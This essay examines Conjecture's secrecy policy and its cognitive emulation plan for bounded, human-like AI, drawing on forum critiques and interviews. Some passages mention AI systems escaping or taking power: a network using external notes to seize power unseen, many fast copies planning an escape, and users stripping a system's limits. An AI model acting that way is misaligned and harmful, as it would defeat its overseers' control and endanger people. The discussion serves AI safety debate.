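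The answers hold under fairly large changes to the estimates. Withholding the training trick is the better choice until *p* falls to 5%, or until the head start shrinks to about 18 days. Withholding the safety argument would become the better choice only if its chance of helping capabilities reached one in three. The examples share the same *t* and *h*, so their answers differ only because of the chance of misuse and the value of criticism.

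The risk of human extinction makes *h* enormous, but it doesn't by itself favor secrecy, because people value alignment research for its potential to prevent the same disaster. If the disaster is worse, a lost month of research and a saved month matter more in the same proportion, so the comparison doesn't change. For *h* to rise relative to *v*, an earlier AGI has to do some harm besides reducing research time. It might, because governments would also have less time to act. Even so, *h* would have to be about seventeen times larger to justify hiding the safety argument.

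Applying the test to each idea separately ignores how ideas can combine, which is a reason for more secrecy than the test would require. Five results that are each useless to a capabilities company might together make a strong method, and a researcher who judged them one at a time would publish all five.

The same calculation also shows when to release a secret, which Conjecture's policy did not specify. Once other companies have found the training trick themselves, publishing it no longer gives them a head start, so *t* and the expected harm are both zero, but publishing still has a small value. With these numbers, Conjecture should release the trick after about six months, or whenever somebody else publishes it.

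There are also options between publishing and withholding. One EA Forum commenter, discussing information hazards, favoured releasing information in whatever way gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. Often that means publishing openly, for instance when the bad actors already know the information or can't use it, but in other cases it means telling a few chosen people. Selective sharing can preserve much of *v* while keeping *p* low, though each additional person makes a leak more likely.

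### The reason given for cognitive emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* announced the company's plan for AI that reasons in human-like, understandable steps. It said in one sentence that the company would not share much technical detail "for now" because most other actors were racing for "as powerful and general AIs as possible".

That reason covers who might read the details but not how the details could help them. A race makes a useful idea more dangerous, because companies will adopt it faster and have less patience for safety work. It also means that publishing the idea saves them less time, since companies that search harder would find it sooner themselves. A race doesn't make a useless idea useful, so the decision depends mostly on *p*, the chance that the withheld methods would have helped.

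Conjecture's own description suggests that the chance was low. It called its approach a slower path to AGI and compared two chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue relied on a great deal of specialised human work, whereas DeepMind's later AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Conjecture noted that AlphaZero was more powerful and in some sense simpler. Its own plan was to put human knowledge back into the design, which places it closer to Deep Blue. A company that only wanted to win the race would seem to have no use for such a plan. Conjecture also did not claim to have invented any of the ideas, and named other researchers who had proposed similar ones.

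One commenter on the announcement did not understand why Conjecture would want to hide methods for controlling powerful AI. The commenter was also confused about how a system able to take over a human task would be less general than existing models, and asked whether Conjecture meant to sell the systems themselves or the ability to align them.

The best reason for withholding the work is that a recipe for building useful systems out of understandable parts may also be a recipe for building stronger ones. Conjecture wanted its systems to speed up alignment research enormously, and such systems could speed up other research as well. The limits on their abilities would be a separate part of the design, which another company could leave out. Conjecture came close to admitting this when it offered a test for telling its own kind of system from "slightly fancier unaligned AGI" and warned that a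 malicious or negligent user could still ruin everything. Another commenter understood the plan as combining several modest networks to do what no single network of that size could. If that reading was right, any company could use the method to get more out of its existing models.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an EA Forum essay, makes a similar argument about copying a human brain into software. Researchers have to partly understand the brain before they can copy one. If that understanding gives them no power, they have not got far, and if it does, AI companies will probably take it. Conjecture did not plan to copy brains, but it faced the same difficulty, because each working piece of human-like reasoning would be useful to others before the complete, safe system was finished.

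A slow and safe programme could still produce dangerous details, because a company with no interest in Conjecture's whole design might want one component to attach to a large network. That danger could justify withholding methods for building things, but not an argument that the finished system would stay within its limits, or a description of the result that would show the plan had failed. Conjecture could have separated the two, and the race it described is a reason to do so carefully.

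The explanation also leaves out a possible benefit of publishing, that others might copy the safer design. In a LessWrong discussion of tools that help people work more closely with existing AI models, one participant asked why an impressive tool wouldn't lead people to build more like it, in place of the opaque systems that large companies were making. The reply was that anything that helps people build powerful AI can also help them build the dangerous kind, and that the hard question is whether this outweighs the good. Conjecture was offering an alternative to the usual way of building AI, so it had more to gain than most from being copied.

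### What outsiders could not settle

Nobody can estimate *p* or *t* for a method without knowing what the method is. Conjecture may have had a technique that would have been very useful to OpenAI, or it may have had only an outline and some early experiments. The announcement would have read the same either way. Other companies later built far stronger systems without the withheld details, though they might have moved faster with them.

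Conjecture knew the content, so it could judge the danger better than outsiders could, but it was badly placed to judge the value of their criticism, *v*. Researchers would already have dealt with any objection they could foresee, so people who hold a secret will tend to underestimate *v*, especially when the secret is a plan they have staked the company on.

Conjecture did get some outside opinion. It thanked external reviewers in the announcement, which had gone through review under the infohazard policy. It did not name them or make clear whether they had seen the withheld details or only the text to be published.

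Leahy's replies to readers show that secrecy could also cover the reasons for a belief. In one early exchange he confirmed that Conjecture held a particular expectation, then apologised that explaining why might be infohazardous. He was unsure how hazardous the explanation was, and wanted to think longer and put it through internal review first. His answer was cautious and honest, but it gave the reader no way to test the conclusion.

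Conjecture's later statements did not weigh the drawbacks of secrecy against its benefits. In June 2023, its executives replied to the anonymous critics that they had argued for making AI companies' safety plans more visible, and offered to help create a questionnaire that every AI organisation would answer. They did not explain how this fitted with withholding the details of their own plan. On Conjecture's research page, the next entry after the February 2023 announcement is the roadmap of December 2024.

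As of 2026, Leahy and his colleagues do not appear to have published any assessment of whether the secrecy was worthwhile. Conjecture could have produced a useful one without revealing its secret ideas by counting how many of them other groups later published independently, and how long that took. A typical gap of two months would suggest that the secrecy had gained very little time, while a gap of two years would be good evidence that Leahy was right.

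## What was cognitive emulation?

Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, was a plan to build AI systems whose limits their makers could know in advance. Conjecture announced it in February 2023 and described the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". The company thought bounded systems would be far simpler to build than aligned ones, and a useful step towards them.

An aligned system would do what its users really want, even if they asked for it badly. A bounded system may do exactly what they asked, however foolish, but its makers know the limits of its abilities. In the June 2023 Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, Leahy said that if a user asks to be shot in the foot, an aligned system refuses and brings flowers, whereas a CoEm takes off the whole leg. He added that he did not know how to build an aligned system, or even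 where to start.

Conjecture contrasted its plan with the usual way of building AI, which it summed up as big pretrained models plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "other junk". Engineers train such an end-to-end system as one large network, without designing the steps between input and output. A CoEm would instead consist of simpler parts, designed using as much human knowledge as possible.

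### Emulating thought instead of brains

The name caused some confusion because the economist Robin Hanson had already popularised "em" for a simulation of a particular person's brain. Conjecture wanted to emulate thought processes, not neurons, and argued that this was closer to what "emulation" usually means in computing. A program that emulates an old games console, for example, runs the old games correctly without copying the console's circuits.

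A CoEm would follow the steps of a human line of reasoning. Conjecture did not mind whether a neural network or ordinary code carried out those steps, as long as the results matched what a human mind would logically do and the component did not "leak", meaning that nothing unexpected could happen in the background without a warning to users.

Ems and CoEms would also be safe for different reasons. People who favour ems trust that an accurate copy will behave like the person, although its inner workings are as obscure as any brain's. Conjecture wanted people to trust a CoEm because they could see how it worked.

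Some readers missed the distinction. One commenter on Conjecture's announcement asked how the plan differed from theoretical neuroscience, and another expected it to take 10 to 15 years, partly because the brain is so complex. That estimate is for a different project, though the name made the mistake easy to make. Leahy admitted in June that the name suggested a person in a box.

### Keeping track of Magic

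Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody understands how. The term covers most of modern machine learning. Engineers usually give AI new abilities by adding more Magic, through bigger networks and more computing power. Conjecture wanted to use less Magic, and to record where the remaining Magic was and why the system needed it. It accepted that many useful functions would need some.

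It modeled this record-keeping on Rust, a programming language that normally rejects code that could misuse the computer's memory. Programmers have to put operations that Rust cannot check in blocks marked "unsafe", so if a memory fault turns up later, others know which blocks to examine first. A CoEm would mark its Magic in a similar way.

The comparison is useful, but Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, enforces the language's rule automatically. Conjecture did not describe anything that would do the same for a CoEm's reasoning. A fault in an unsafe block can damage the rest of a program, and a language model's mistakes can spread just as easily because the next component reads whatever text the model passes on.

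Conjecture's best-known line about the plan was that its systems should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The famous chess programs Deep Blue and AlphaZero don't meet that standard. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, and AlphaZero relied on a network whose way of evaluating positions nobody had written down. A human player considers a few moves and can usually give a reason for each.

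But one chess player, who put their own rating at about 1400, replied that they did not play this way. They searched only a few moves ahead and found good moves mostly through an "entirely opaque intuition" trained by playing many games and solving puzzles. To them, AlphaZero was the first program that seemed to play as they did.

The player had identified a real problem, which Conjecture had partly acknowledged by counting much of human intuition as Magic. A system that faithfully copied a strong player would contain a lot of Magic, and removing it would make the system play unlike any human. The plan made the most sense for tasks where people already reason in steps they can explain.

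### Predicting what a system can do

Researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's errors on its training task will shrink as they add data and computing power. Conjecture pointed out that these forecasts could not be used to predict which abilities the model will have. Its example was GPT-3, whose users were still discovering new abilities and new ways for it to fail long after its release. A developer who scales up models this way may not notice when a harmless system becomes a dangerous one. Conjecture hoped that people who understood each part of a system could predict what the whole could do.

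Alfour described the same worry eleven weeks before the announcement in *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, an online discussion with Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center. Alfour argued that people are bad at predicting "phase shifts", the points at which a system starts to represent knowledge or values in a new way. He expected these shifts to arise when systems interact a lot with the outside world, and thought developers who trained models without much care for their internals would have a head start.

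Alfour also doubted that looking inside a network would be enough. A model that can take notes on the internet may keep part of its thinking there, where a tool that examines only the network would miss it. Christiano agreed that a network with even a pencil and paper can think in ways that the network alone cannot, and that the two together could deliberately take power from everyone without the network representing this internally.

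This is a good reason to design the whole system, as Conjecture proposed, instead of studying only the network. It is also a problem for Conjecture, because a CoEm would be a combination of networks, code and stored notes. To bound its capabilities, its makers would have to know what the parts could do together as well as how each one works.

Christiano was more hopeful about the usual methods. He thought researchers could find out whether most safety techniques worked by testing them on models too weak to cause a catastrophe. For example, a developer whose plan depends on understanding a model's internals can check whether they understand the internals of today's models. Alfour expected many techniques that worked in the laboratory to fail in more complicated surroundings. If Christiano was right, Conjecture had less reason to give up on end-to-end systems.

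### Staying within the human range

Conjecture wanted systems "as safe as humans", for the same reasons that humans are safe when they are. It claimed only that we know from long experience how people behave and roughly how much damage they can do, not that people are naturally aligned or that human thinking would hold up through a hundred thousand years of self-improvement. Laws and institutions depend on this knowledge of people. They also rest on the unstated assumption that nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else, and Conjecture thought they would fail for AGI because no one could ensure that an AGI stayed within that limit.

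This led Conjecture to propose a test for telling a CoEm from an ordinary unaligned AGI. It should be possible to replace the people in a system with CoEms without breaking the system or drastically changing how it behaves. Suppose a bank has one clerk who approves loans and another who checks the approvals. If a CoEm replaces the first clerk, the second should still be able to follow the reasons for each loan and catch the bad ones.

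"Human-level" is hard to pin down, however. Leahy described a CoEm to Spencer Greenberg, host of Clearer Thinking, as a system as smart as humans and no smarter. Greenberg replied that Deep Blue was already superhuman at chess and that ChatGPT had read more than any person ever could. Leahy agreed that his description might not be the best way to put it, and offered "solves problems the way humans solve them" instead. Such a system would still outperform people in some respects, for example because it would not need sleep.

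Leahy also said that, as a rough upper limit, a CoEm should not be able to invent any technology that the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented. He thought that technologies beyond von Neumann's reach probably existed and would be extremely dangerous. The aim was to give a person the equivalent of about a thousand extra ordinary human minds, rather than one mind a thousand times smarter.

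But earlier in the same conversation, Leahy had said that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war. So a CoEm's safety would depend on its goals, if it had any, and on who was using it, as well as on the limit on how it thinks.

### Ability without desires

In the last part of the proposal, Conjecture observed that people are "sorta, kinda, sometimes, corrigible-ish", meaning somewhat willing to accept correction, and that they can apply themselves to almost any goal. Speedrunners put enormous effort into the arbitrary goal of finishing a video game as fast as possible, and employees will do many kinds of work for pay. Conjecture expected a system that reasoned like a human to be just as easy to redirect. It thought emotions, values and desires were mostly a separate matter that designers could largely leave out.

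Leahy said in June that a CoEm was not an agent, meaning that it would not pursue aims of its own. It would have no emotions or personality, and would apply its reasoning to the user's aims.

This fits badly with the idea that CoEms would be safe for the same reasons as humans. When Greenberg asked why people don't destroy the world to get what they want, Leahy answered that most of them dislike hurting others, and that society punishes those who do it anyway. A CoEm without emotions or values would not have that dislike. A decent person using one still would, so the comparison with human safety seems to apply to the person and the CoEm together. A CoEm used by a cruel person, or running unsupervised, would lack the restraint that Leahy thought kept most people from hurting others.

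### The finished system

Conjecture expected the five parts to produce a system with these properties:

- People can understand, find and build all the machine-learning and other computing components in it.
- It contains little enough Magic for its makers to put limits on its abilities and on the consequences of using it.
- They understand it well enough to be sure that its behaviour and abilities will not suddenly change.
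- It stays within a roughly human range of ability, and when something goes wrong it tends to fail as a human would, not in completely unpredictable ways.
- A careful user can apply it to many useful problems without its straying into dangerous behaviour.

Conjecture first wrote that CoEms would limit systems to the human range, then corrected this in a footnote to "allow the user to limit". Staying within that range therefore depends on a "careful user". Conjecture gave no numbers for any of the properties and did not say how to measure Magic or decide that a system had too much.

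### An invented example: one drug, thirty papers

Conjecture published no worked example, so this one, including its division into steps, is invented. Ruth, a doctor, wants to know whether a sleeping pill makes older patients fall more often. A database contains 30 papers on the subject. Twelve compare the pill with a placebo, but two of the twelve report the same trial.

Ruth first gives all 30 papers to a single large language model, which answers that patients on the pill had 32% more falls. She can see the papers and the answer. If she asks for the reasoning, the model will write an explanation, but she cannot tell whether it describes what happened inside the network. Leahy made this point about GPT-4, saying that it may give a completely different explanation if a user deletes the first one and asks again.

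She then tries a pipeline, a chain of small steps in which each step leaves a record:

| Step | What does the work | What Ruth can see | Magic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the papers | Database search | The search terms and 30 titles | No |
| Keep those that compare the pill with a placebo | Small language model | 30 yes-or-no verdicts, each with a supporting sentence from the paper | Yes |
| Copy the patients and falls in each group | Small language model | 48 numbers, each with a page reference | Yes |
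| Remove repeated trials | Code that compares registration numbers | The pair of papers it matched | No |
| Add up and compare | Ordinary arithmetic | Every sum | No |
| Write the summary | Small language model | The text, next to the figures | Yes |

After the fourth step, 11 trials remain, with 4,000 patients on the pill and 4,000 on the placebo. There were 240 falls on the pill and 200 on the placebo, so the pill group had 20% more. The single model got 32% because it counted one large trial twice. That trial had 1,000 patients in each group, with 90 falls on the pill and 50 on the placebo. Adding it a second time gives 330 falls against 250, with 5,000 patients in each group.

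The table also shows that the other ten trials together had 150 falls in each group, which neither summary mentions. The whole difference comes from one trial, so Ruth should read that paper closely before changing any prescriptions.

Three of the six steps still depend on Magic. Suppose the second step rejects a paper that Ruth thinks is relevant. She can see the verdict and the sentence that supposedly justifies it, but if she wants to know why the model read the sentence that way, she has no better way to find out than she had with the large model. She does know which steps use Magic, as Conjecture wanted. She can check all 78 verdicts and numbers in an afternoon, or test the small model on papers she has already classified. She could also test the large model on old reviews, but she would learn only how often it was wrong, not at which step.

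The pipeline would also pass a simple version of the replacement test, because a research assistant with the same written instructions could do the second step and the other five steps would run as before.

The example favours Conjecture because the pipeline follows a written procedure that medical researchers already have for reviewing trials, whereas nobody has a comparable procedure for thinking of a new drug.

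### Can people split science into steps?

Leahy thought much more of science could work like Ruth's pipeline. He told Greenberg that a CoEm asked to write a program would return it with a record of the reasoning that produced it. A user could "double-click" on any part of the record to see which fact or logical step it was based on. He stressed that CoEms were "systems, not models", meaning software that contained neural networks among many other components.

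He used his own computer as evidence. He did not know how most of it worked, but in principle he could ask the engineers who designed the processor, read a book on the physics of transistors, or inspect the operating system. Thousands of people had to explain their part to others for the computer to exist, so there was an unbroken chain of human reasoning behind it, and no step required more than human intelligence.

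Greenberg replied that scientists often follow hunches they cannot explain. Others can inspect their work only later, when they run an experiment and defend the result. Leahy largely agreed. He estimated that it might take fifty years to reproduce human intuition in an understandable form, but thought language models were already a good enough substitute. The models would supply the hunches, and the rest of the system would connect them in steps people could follow.

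He also argued that people overrate hunches. In his view, most science happens on paper and between people, through tools and institutions. These have to be fairly simple, because people can hold only about seven things in short-term memory and must express their thoughts in imprecise words. He said he was not certain any of this would work as he described.

Leahy's computer example shows that people can explain a finished invention step by step, but not that a machine can invent things that way, which was Greenberg's point. If language models provide the hunches, the Magic is in the part of the system that generates ideas. That may be acceptable when another component can easily test an idea, as with a program that either runs or crashes. It is less reassuring when the idea is a plan whose effects nobody can check in advance.

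Alfour had also given a reason for doubt in his discussion with Christiano. He said that people are very bad at breaking complex ideas into smaller, more manageable ones unless they get a lot of quantitative feedback, and his main examples were psychology, sociology and philosophy. Breaking human reasoning into understandable components looks like the same kind of task. Leahy would presumably answer that scientists have already done much of this by learning to explain themselves to each other.

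### Language models, AutoGPT and the predecessors

A CoEm could contain large language models. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, a later page on Conjecture's website, contrasts two approaches. In the usual approach, a company trains a very powerful model as a "core brain", makes it as general as possible, adds agents on top, and gives it open access to tools. In Conjecture's approach, developers train language models for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly. They first automate ordinary workflows, then use the results to take on harder ones.

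Software built around a language model is not necessarily a CoEm, either. AutoGPT, which became popular in the spring of 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop. Leahy once told it to do some impressive science. It made a plan, searched the web, opened a page, and saved a note that a certain class of compounds looked promising for cancer research. It showed him each command and, by default, waited for his approval. Yet he said he expected systems like this to end the world. In AutoGPT, the black box, GPT-4, chooses the steps as well as carrying them out, and a user can switch off the approvals. In a CoEm, as Leahy described it, people would understand how the system got from one step to the next, and the goals would come from the user.

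Conjecture credited Chris Olah and Ought with similar ideas and, to a lesser degree, John Wentworth, Christiano, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and others. It did not explain what it had taken from each.

The closest precedent was probably Ought, a nonprofit that studied whether people could answer hard questions by dividing them into small pieces and working on each separately, and later applied the idea to language models. One reader of the announcement asked whether Conjecture's approach was very similar to Ought's. Ought wanted understandable steps so that people could supervise AI systems and trust their answers. Conjecture's main addition seems to have been the aim of also using those steps to keep a system within the human range of ability.

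Olah is a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, so he starts from networks that already exist. One commenter guessed that Conjecture would do a lot of interpretability work, identifying parts of a language model and explaining them to leave less and less Magic. That would have built on the company's earlier research, but Conjecture did not confirm the guess in the announcement.

Christiano's approach differs more. In his discussion with Alfour, he described training one AI to make plans while other AIs help people judge a sample of them, so that bad actions reliably receive low scores. The planner can remain a large network that nobody fully understands, whereas Conjecture was trying to use less of this Magic. Wentworth works on whether different minds will arrive at the same basic concepts. If they do, people have a better chance of understanding what a machine's components mean. MIRI,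 where Yudkowsky works, has long argued that people should understand a powerful AI before they build one.

### What the systems were for

Conjecture planned to use CoEms, which would be bounded systems, to speed up research, especially on alignment methods that would work for superintelligent AI. It did not expect them to look after humanity's interests without supervision. It hoped to solve alignment this way before anyone deployed an AGI, and so end what it called the acute risk period. The plan was to build stronger systems only after alignment was solved. Conjecture also wanted researchers to learn all they could from existing models before making more powerful ones.

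In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (April 2023), Leahy said that a CoEm could do science or run a company. One of the first things he would do with it was produce a lot of economic value and trade with everybody, offering them whatever they wanted if they agreed not to build AGI. He expected Conjecture to partner with one or more national governments, and to work with politicians, the military and intelligence services to keep the system secure. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, a LessWrong post from the same month, quotes several of his remarks.

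The security mattered because the limits would be easy to remove. Leahy thought someone could easily make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent by changing some variables, and that whoever did it would die. He told Clearer Thinking that breaking such a system's safety guarantees would often make it stronger. If someone ran a CoEm in a loop like AutoGPT's and told it to build nanotechnology, the limits would no longer hold. He imagined a 200-page manual of things not to do, and said that everyone would die if the system leaked and people on the internet removed its protections.

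These remarks explain much better than the announcement why Conjecture withheld technical details, because they confirm that another company could leave out the limits and get a stronger system. Leahy said a laboratory with such a system would not want a "paper trail of how to build it", and asked everyone to stop publishing.

They also weaken the proposal's main claim. Conjecture had promised systems that would stay within known limits because people understood them. By Leahy's account, the systems would stay within those limits only while careful people controlled them and kept everyone else away. This could still be better than a system nobody understands, since careful people would at least know what to avoid. But the plan would depend heavily on who controlled the system, and Conjecture never said who should supervise those people.

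### What Conjecture stated and what it withheld

By the end of June 2023, Conjecture and Leahy had stated:

- the goal of bounded rather than aligned systems, and the five properties they should have;
- the general form, which was software that combined neural networks with other components and kept a record of its reasoning;
- the replacement test, and the rule that builders should mark every use of Magic;
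- the intended uses, from alignment research to trading for promises not to build AGI;
- the main weaknesses, which were slow development, misuse and limits that a user could remove.

They had not published the following, either because they were keeping it secret or because they had not worked it out:

- which components a CoEm would contain, and how these would pass information to each other;
- a way to measure Magic, or to show that a whole system would stay within the human range;
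- any limit on how fast a CoEm could run or how many copies could work together;
- a prototype, an experiment or a result;
- a budget or a timetable.

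## Could outsiders judge the agenda from what was published?

Some readers of the February 2023 announcement complained that Conjecture had published too little for anyone to evaluate cognitive emulation. Others wrote that the plan looked poor based on what had been published. A critic could hold both views, because Conjecture had described what it wanted to build but not how it would build it. Outsiders could therefore consider whether a bounded, human-like system would be safe or useful, but they had very little information for judging whether Conjecture could build one.

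### Requests for one concrete step

In the thread under Conjecture's announcement, one reader asked the company to name a concrete research path it was following, and expected alignment problems to show up in it. Another found the approach compelling in the abstract and asked what it involved in practice. That reader had closely studied only one published result in the area, an explanation of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. The explanation was a clear fit only for single-layer models doing linear regression, which are nothing like a large language model. The reader asked how much further Conjecture expected to get, and which papers to read in the meantime.

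A blunter commenter had no idea what the post was supposed to mean. If people could simply make human-like systems without Magic, this commenter wrote, there would not be much of an alignment problem. They accepted that Conjecture might have a secret method but thought the published text alone sounded like "a wish". Another commenter called the post a list of desired properties with no "how", but was glad Conjecture had posted it.

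A research agenda normally gives a goal, a route, and reasons to expect the route to work. Conjecture published only the goal and its reasons for wanting it, so "a wish" is a fair description of the text, though not necessarily of the company's unpublished work. One more sympathetic reader could not be optimistic without details, but thought Conjecture at least understood why easy versions, such as telling a stronger model to imitate a nice human, would fail.

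On 9 March, twelve days after the announcement, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023) published a more orderly set of requests in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*. They had worked with a third reader, apparently the Charlotte whose views they quote. Each of the three reread the announcement and wrote down questions alone before they merged their lists.

Charlotte used some of her questions to argue that people who fully understood a CoEm today might still be surprised by what it could do after it had learned more. Similarly, neuroscientists who completely understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same person will be able to do at thirty. She added that people and advanced AIs can both carry out any computation in principle, so what matters is whether a system can do a task in a reasonable time with few enough errors. Forecasting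 how those errors fall with experience seemed to her about as hard for an understandable AI as for any other.

The three also doubted Conjecture's claim that people are easy to redirect. They asked how one would change the goals of an equally clever and powerful neighbour, and wrote that one usually changes only the neighbour's incentives.

Orpheus16 and NicholasKees acknowledged that good answers to some questions might involve infohazards, but hoped that Conjecture could answer others safely. Leahy called their questions great and wrote that Conjecture was collecting questions and planned a follow-up post "in the next couple of weeks". Much later, another reader, Mikhail Samin, asked whether the company still planned to write it, but nobody replied.

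The table below condenses their questions to nine and adds one about speed that Igor Ivanov raised in the comments under their list. The last column compares each question with the policy's five presumptive infohazards, all of which concern faster training. The entries are judgements, because nobody outside the company knows what the answers would have been.

| Question | Did Conjecture answer, and where? | Would an answer have disclosed one of the five? |
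|---|---|---|
| What is an example of a CoEm experiment? | No. A later page on its website gives a starting point, the automation of ordinary workflows, but no experiment. | Avoidable, by choosing an experiment that has nothing to do with training speed |
| What are the building blocks, and what earlier work shows that they can be both powerful and understandable? | In part. Leahy told Clearer Thinking in June 2023 that a CoEm would be software containing neural networks, and gave ordinary computers as an example of something people understand. | Avoidable, by leaving out any method for faster training |
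| How will Conjecture reduce Magic? | In part. The announcement proposed keeping track of Magic, and Leahy described a record of reasoning that users could inspect. Neither explained how to need less of it. | Possibly, since a theory of what networks do may suggest how to train them faster |
| How will it learn about alignment from existing models, and is this just interpretability? | No | Possibly, for the same reason |
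| How can people forecast what an understandable system will be able to do later? | No | Probably not |
| What do we know about building safe systems out of people? | In part. Leahy mentioned conscience and punishment in June 2023. | No |
| What does it mean to redirect a CoEm? | In part. Leahy said in June 2023 that it would have no aims of its own and would apply its reasoning to the user's. | No |
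| Can it compete with systems full of Magic, or does it need worldwide rules against them? | In part. In April 2023 Leahy spoke of trading with everybody in return for not building AGI, and of working with governments. | No |
| How many technical researchers does Conjecture have, and what share will work on CoEms? | No | No |
| Is a CoEm that writes a long text in seconds still human-level? | In part. In June 2023 Leahy moved from "as smart as humans" to solving problems the way humans do. | No |

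Conjecture fully answered none of the ten questions and partly answered six, mostly in interviews. The questions about reducing Magic and learning from existing models come closest to the policy's examples, and readers most wanted answers to them. Orpheus16 and NicholasKees thought the passage on minimising Magic contained the real content, but found it hard to evaluate because Conjecture had barely explained it.

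The policy gives little reason for silence on the others. Its broader test for new projects would cover much of the engineering, but only a strained reading would extend it to what Conjecture meant by redirecting a system, or whether it thought the plan needed new laws. The number of researchers is not one of the five examples, but the share of staff working on CoEms might have hinted at how much secret work there was, which Conjecture preferred not to tell even its own employees.

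Leahy promised a post within weeks, so he probably did not think that every answer was dangerous. The company may not have worked out the answers, or it may have decided that replying in public was a poor use of its time. Outsiders could not distinguish either explanation from secrecy.

### Is a fast human still human-level?

The objection that commenters developed furthest follows from Ivanov's question about speed and doesn't depend on secret information. One commenter had heard from somebody at Conjecture that the plan was to create a human-level system, built roughly like a human, that was safe to run at human speed. The commenter saw no use for this, since you could hire a person instead. They argued that a thousand copies running at a thousand times the speed would be a completely different system, with its own internal pressures, that would still need to be aligned as a whole.

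The arithmetic supports this commenter's point. A thousand copies, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, would do a million years of human thinking in one year. Someone who understood how one copy solves a problem would still not know what all of them might come up with together in that time.

Leahy's aim was more modest, the equivalent of about a thousand additional ordinary minds. That is more like the staff of a medium-sized company, which we have experience with. It could still be very valuable, because a thousand good alignment researchers are not available for hire. But research skill is harder to write down as a series of steps than loan approval is, so the most valuable CoEm would be among the hardest to build.

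Speed also causes trouble for Conjecture's own replacement test. In the bank with two clerks, suppose that the first approves 40 loans a day and the second checks them all. If a CoEm replaces the first clerk and approves 4,000 a day for the same reasons the clerk would have, the checker can look at only one in a hundred, and the safeguard is nearly gone. The bank could replace the checker too, but then no person would be looking at the loans. Or it could easily limit the CoEm to 40 a day in software, but the limit would be just as easy to remove.

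In April 2023 another LessWrong author made a similar argument about politics. In many authoritarian countries people would like to remove the ruler, and a large enough crowd might overwhelm the police. But large protests have to grow from small ones, which are easy to suppress, partly because people need time to communicate. CoEms that planned and coordinated much faster than people could make such governments less stable. The author thought this particular effect might be good, but worried that societies depend on human slowness in ways nobody has listed, so institutions designed for people might not work for CoEms that were human-like in everything but speed. The author also expected any AGI to reshape society severely and thought CoEms might do it more mildly than the alternatives.

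Another commenter imagined many fast copies as a civilisation a little cleverer than ours, with thousands of years to plan its escape. The commenter found this less frightening than the usual story, because beings with something like human values might want to escape but probably wouldn't want to kill everyone. Conjecture hoped to leave most emotions, values and desires out of its systems, so this reassurance would not apply to them.

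A different reader pointed out that nobody knows the upper limit of human ability either. People were bad at arithmetic until they had a positional number system, in which a digit's place determines its value, and then became surprisingly good at it. Some people can talk others into almost anything. So a system kept strictly within the human range might still have abilities that its users had never seen in a person.

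One good reply available to Conjecture was a commenter's suggestion that the proposal could be put into law more easily than most, as a rule that an AI may do nothing you couldn't pay an employee to do. Regulators could test a product against this simple rule task by task. The rule doesn't limit how fast an AI works or how many can run, so it would need at least those two limits added.

### Are people safe enough to copy?

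Conjecture had written that humanity has a lot of experience building broadly beneficial and safe systems out of people. Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, replied that we don't know how to do this, and that this is a major reason for the current mess. He wrote that we don't seem to know how to build a corporation, or an economy, whose most powerful leaders don't behave like film villains and race for AI to make a competitor "dance". Even self-described AGI safety organisations, he added, had raced for capabilities and handed the results to others with few controls. He asked how Conjecture could reconcile its claim with something else it had written, presumably its remark that most other actors were racing for AI as powerful as possible.

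That last point is hard to answer because, in the same short post, Conjecture cited the race as its reason for secrecy and the good record of human institutions as a reason for confidence.

One reply was that people have at least improved, though the person who wrote it was not convinced that this helped. Food companies do not knowingly and routinely poison their customers, and medicine now seems to do more good than harm, neither of which was reliably true in Victorian times. The reply is a fair defence of institutions that regulate familiar things through decades of trial and error. Wei Dai's examples, however, are of institutions facing something new under competition, which is the situation CoEms would create.

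One critic, writing at greater length, argued that individual humans are hard to interpret, hard to persuade, easily manipulated, bad at communicating, and often unethical, and that none of this improves reliably with intelligence. The critic concluded that a designer starting from scratch should aim for something better than a human. The critic also thought that adding human-like minds would leave every economic and political pressure unchanged, and that companies would have more brainpower to pursue the same goals.

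Two people disagreed. One, who had a background in neuroscience, thought that a CoEm would be far easier to control than a person, even if it thought the same way. Its makers could read and edit all of its connections, wipe its memory, restore an earlier version, and run it through the same test thousands of times with small changes, none of which is possible with an employee. The other wrote that it doesn't matter if most people are unethical or easily fooled, because if some person or group has good qualities, some CoEm or group of CoEms could have them too.

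The reply about control is the better of the two, but it applies to any software, including the large networks Conjecture wanted to avoid, which developers can already copy, reset and retest. The commenter's one reason to expect more from a human-like design was that people have long practice in predicting human behaviour, and that this practice misleads them when they apply it to language models. Whether this holds depends on how human-like the system really is, and Conjecture had published nothing by which to judge that. The second reply shows only that a trustworthy CoEm is possible. Someone would still have to identify trustworthy people and work out what makes them trustworthy, which one reader said seemed difficult.

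### Human skill, and the AI that came before deep learning

The chess player who told Conjecture that they found good moves by opaque intuition concluded that human intelligence looked like a lot of opaque neural networks with a rudimentary search function attached. If so, people can explain only the search, which isn't what makes human intelligence impressive, and a CoEm built from explainable steps would be a poor imitation of a person.

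Another sceptic used the history of AI to reach the same conclusion, that building a CoEm would be harder than building an ordinary AGI. To this sceptic, CoEms seemed similar to what researchers had tried to build before deep learning, which uses large trained networks. The sceptic argued that those efforts had failed and that AI started to work only when people switched to what Conjecture called Magic. A few researchers had kept trying the older approach, but the sceptic had seen nothing from them that came close.

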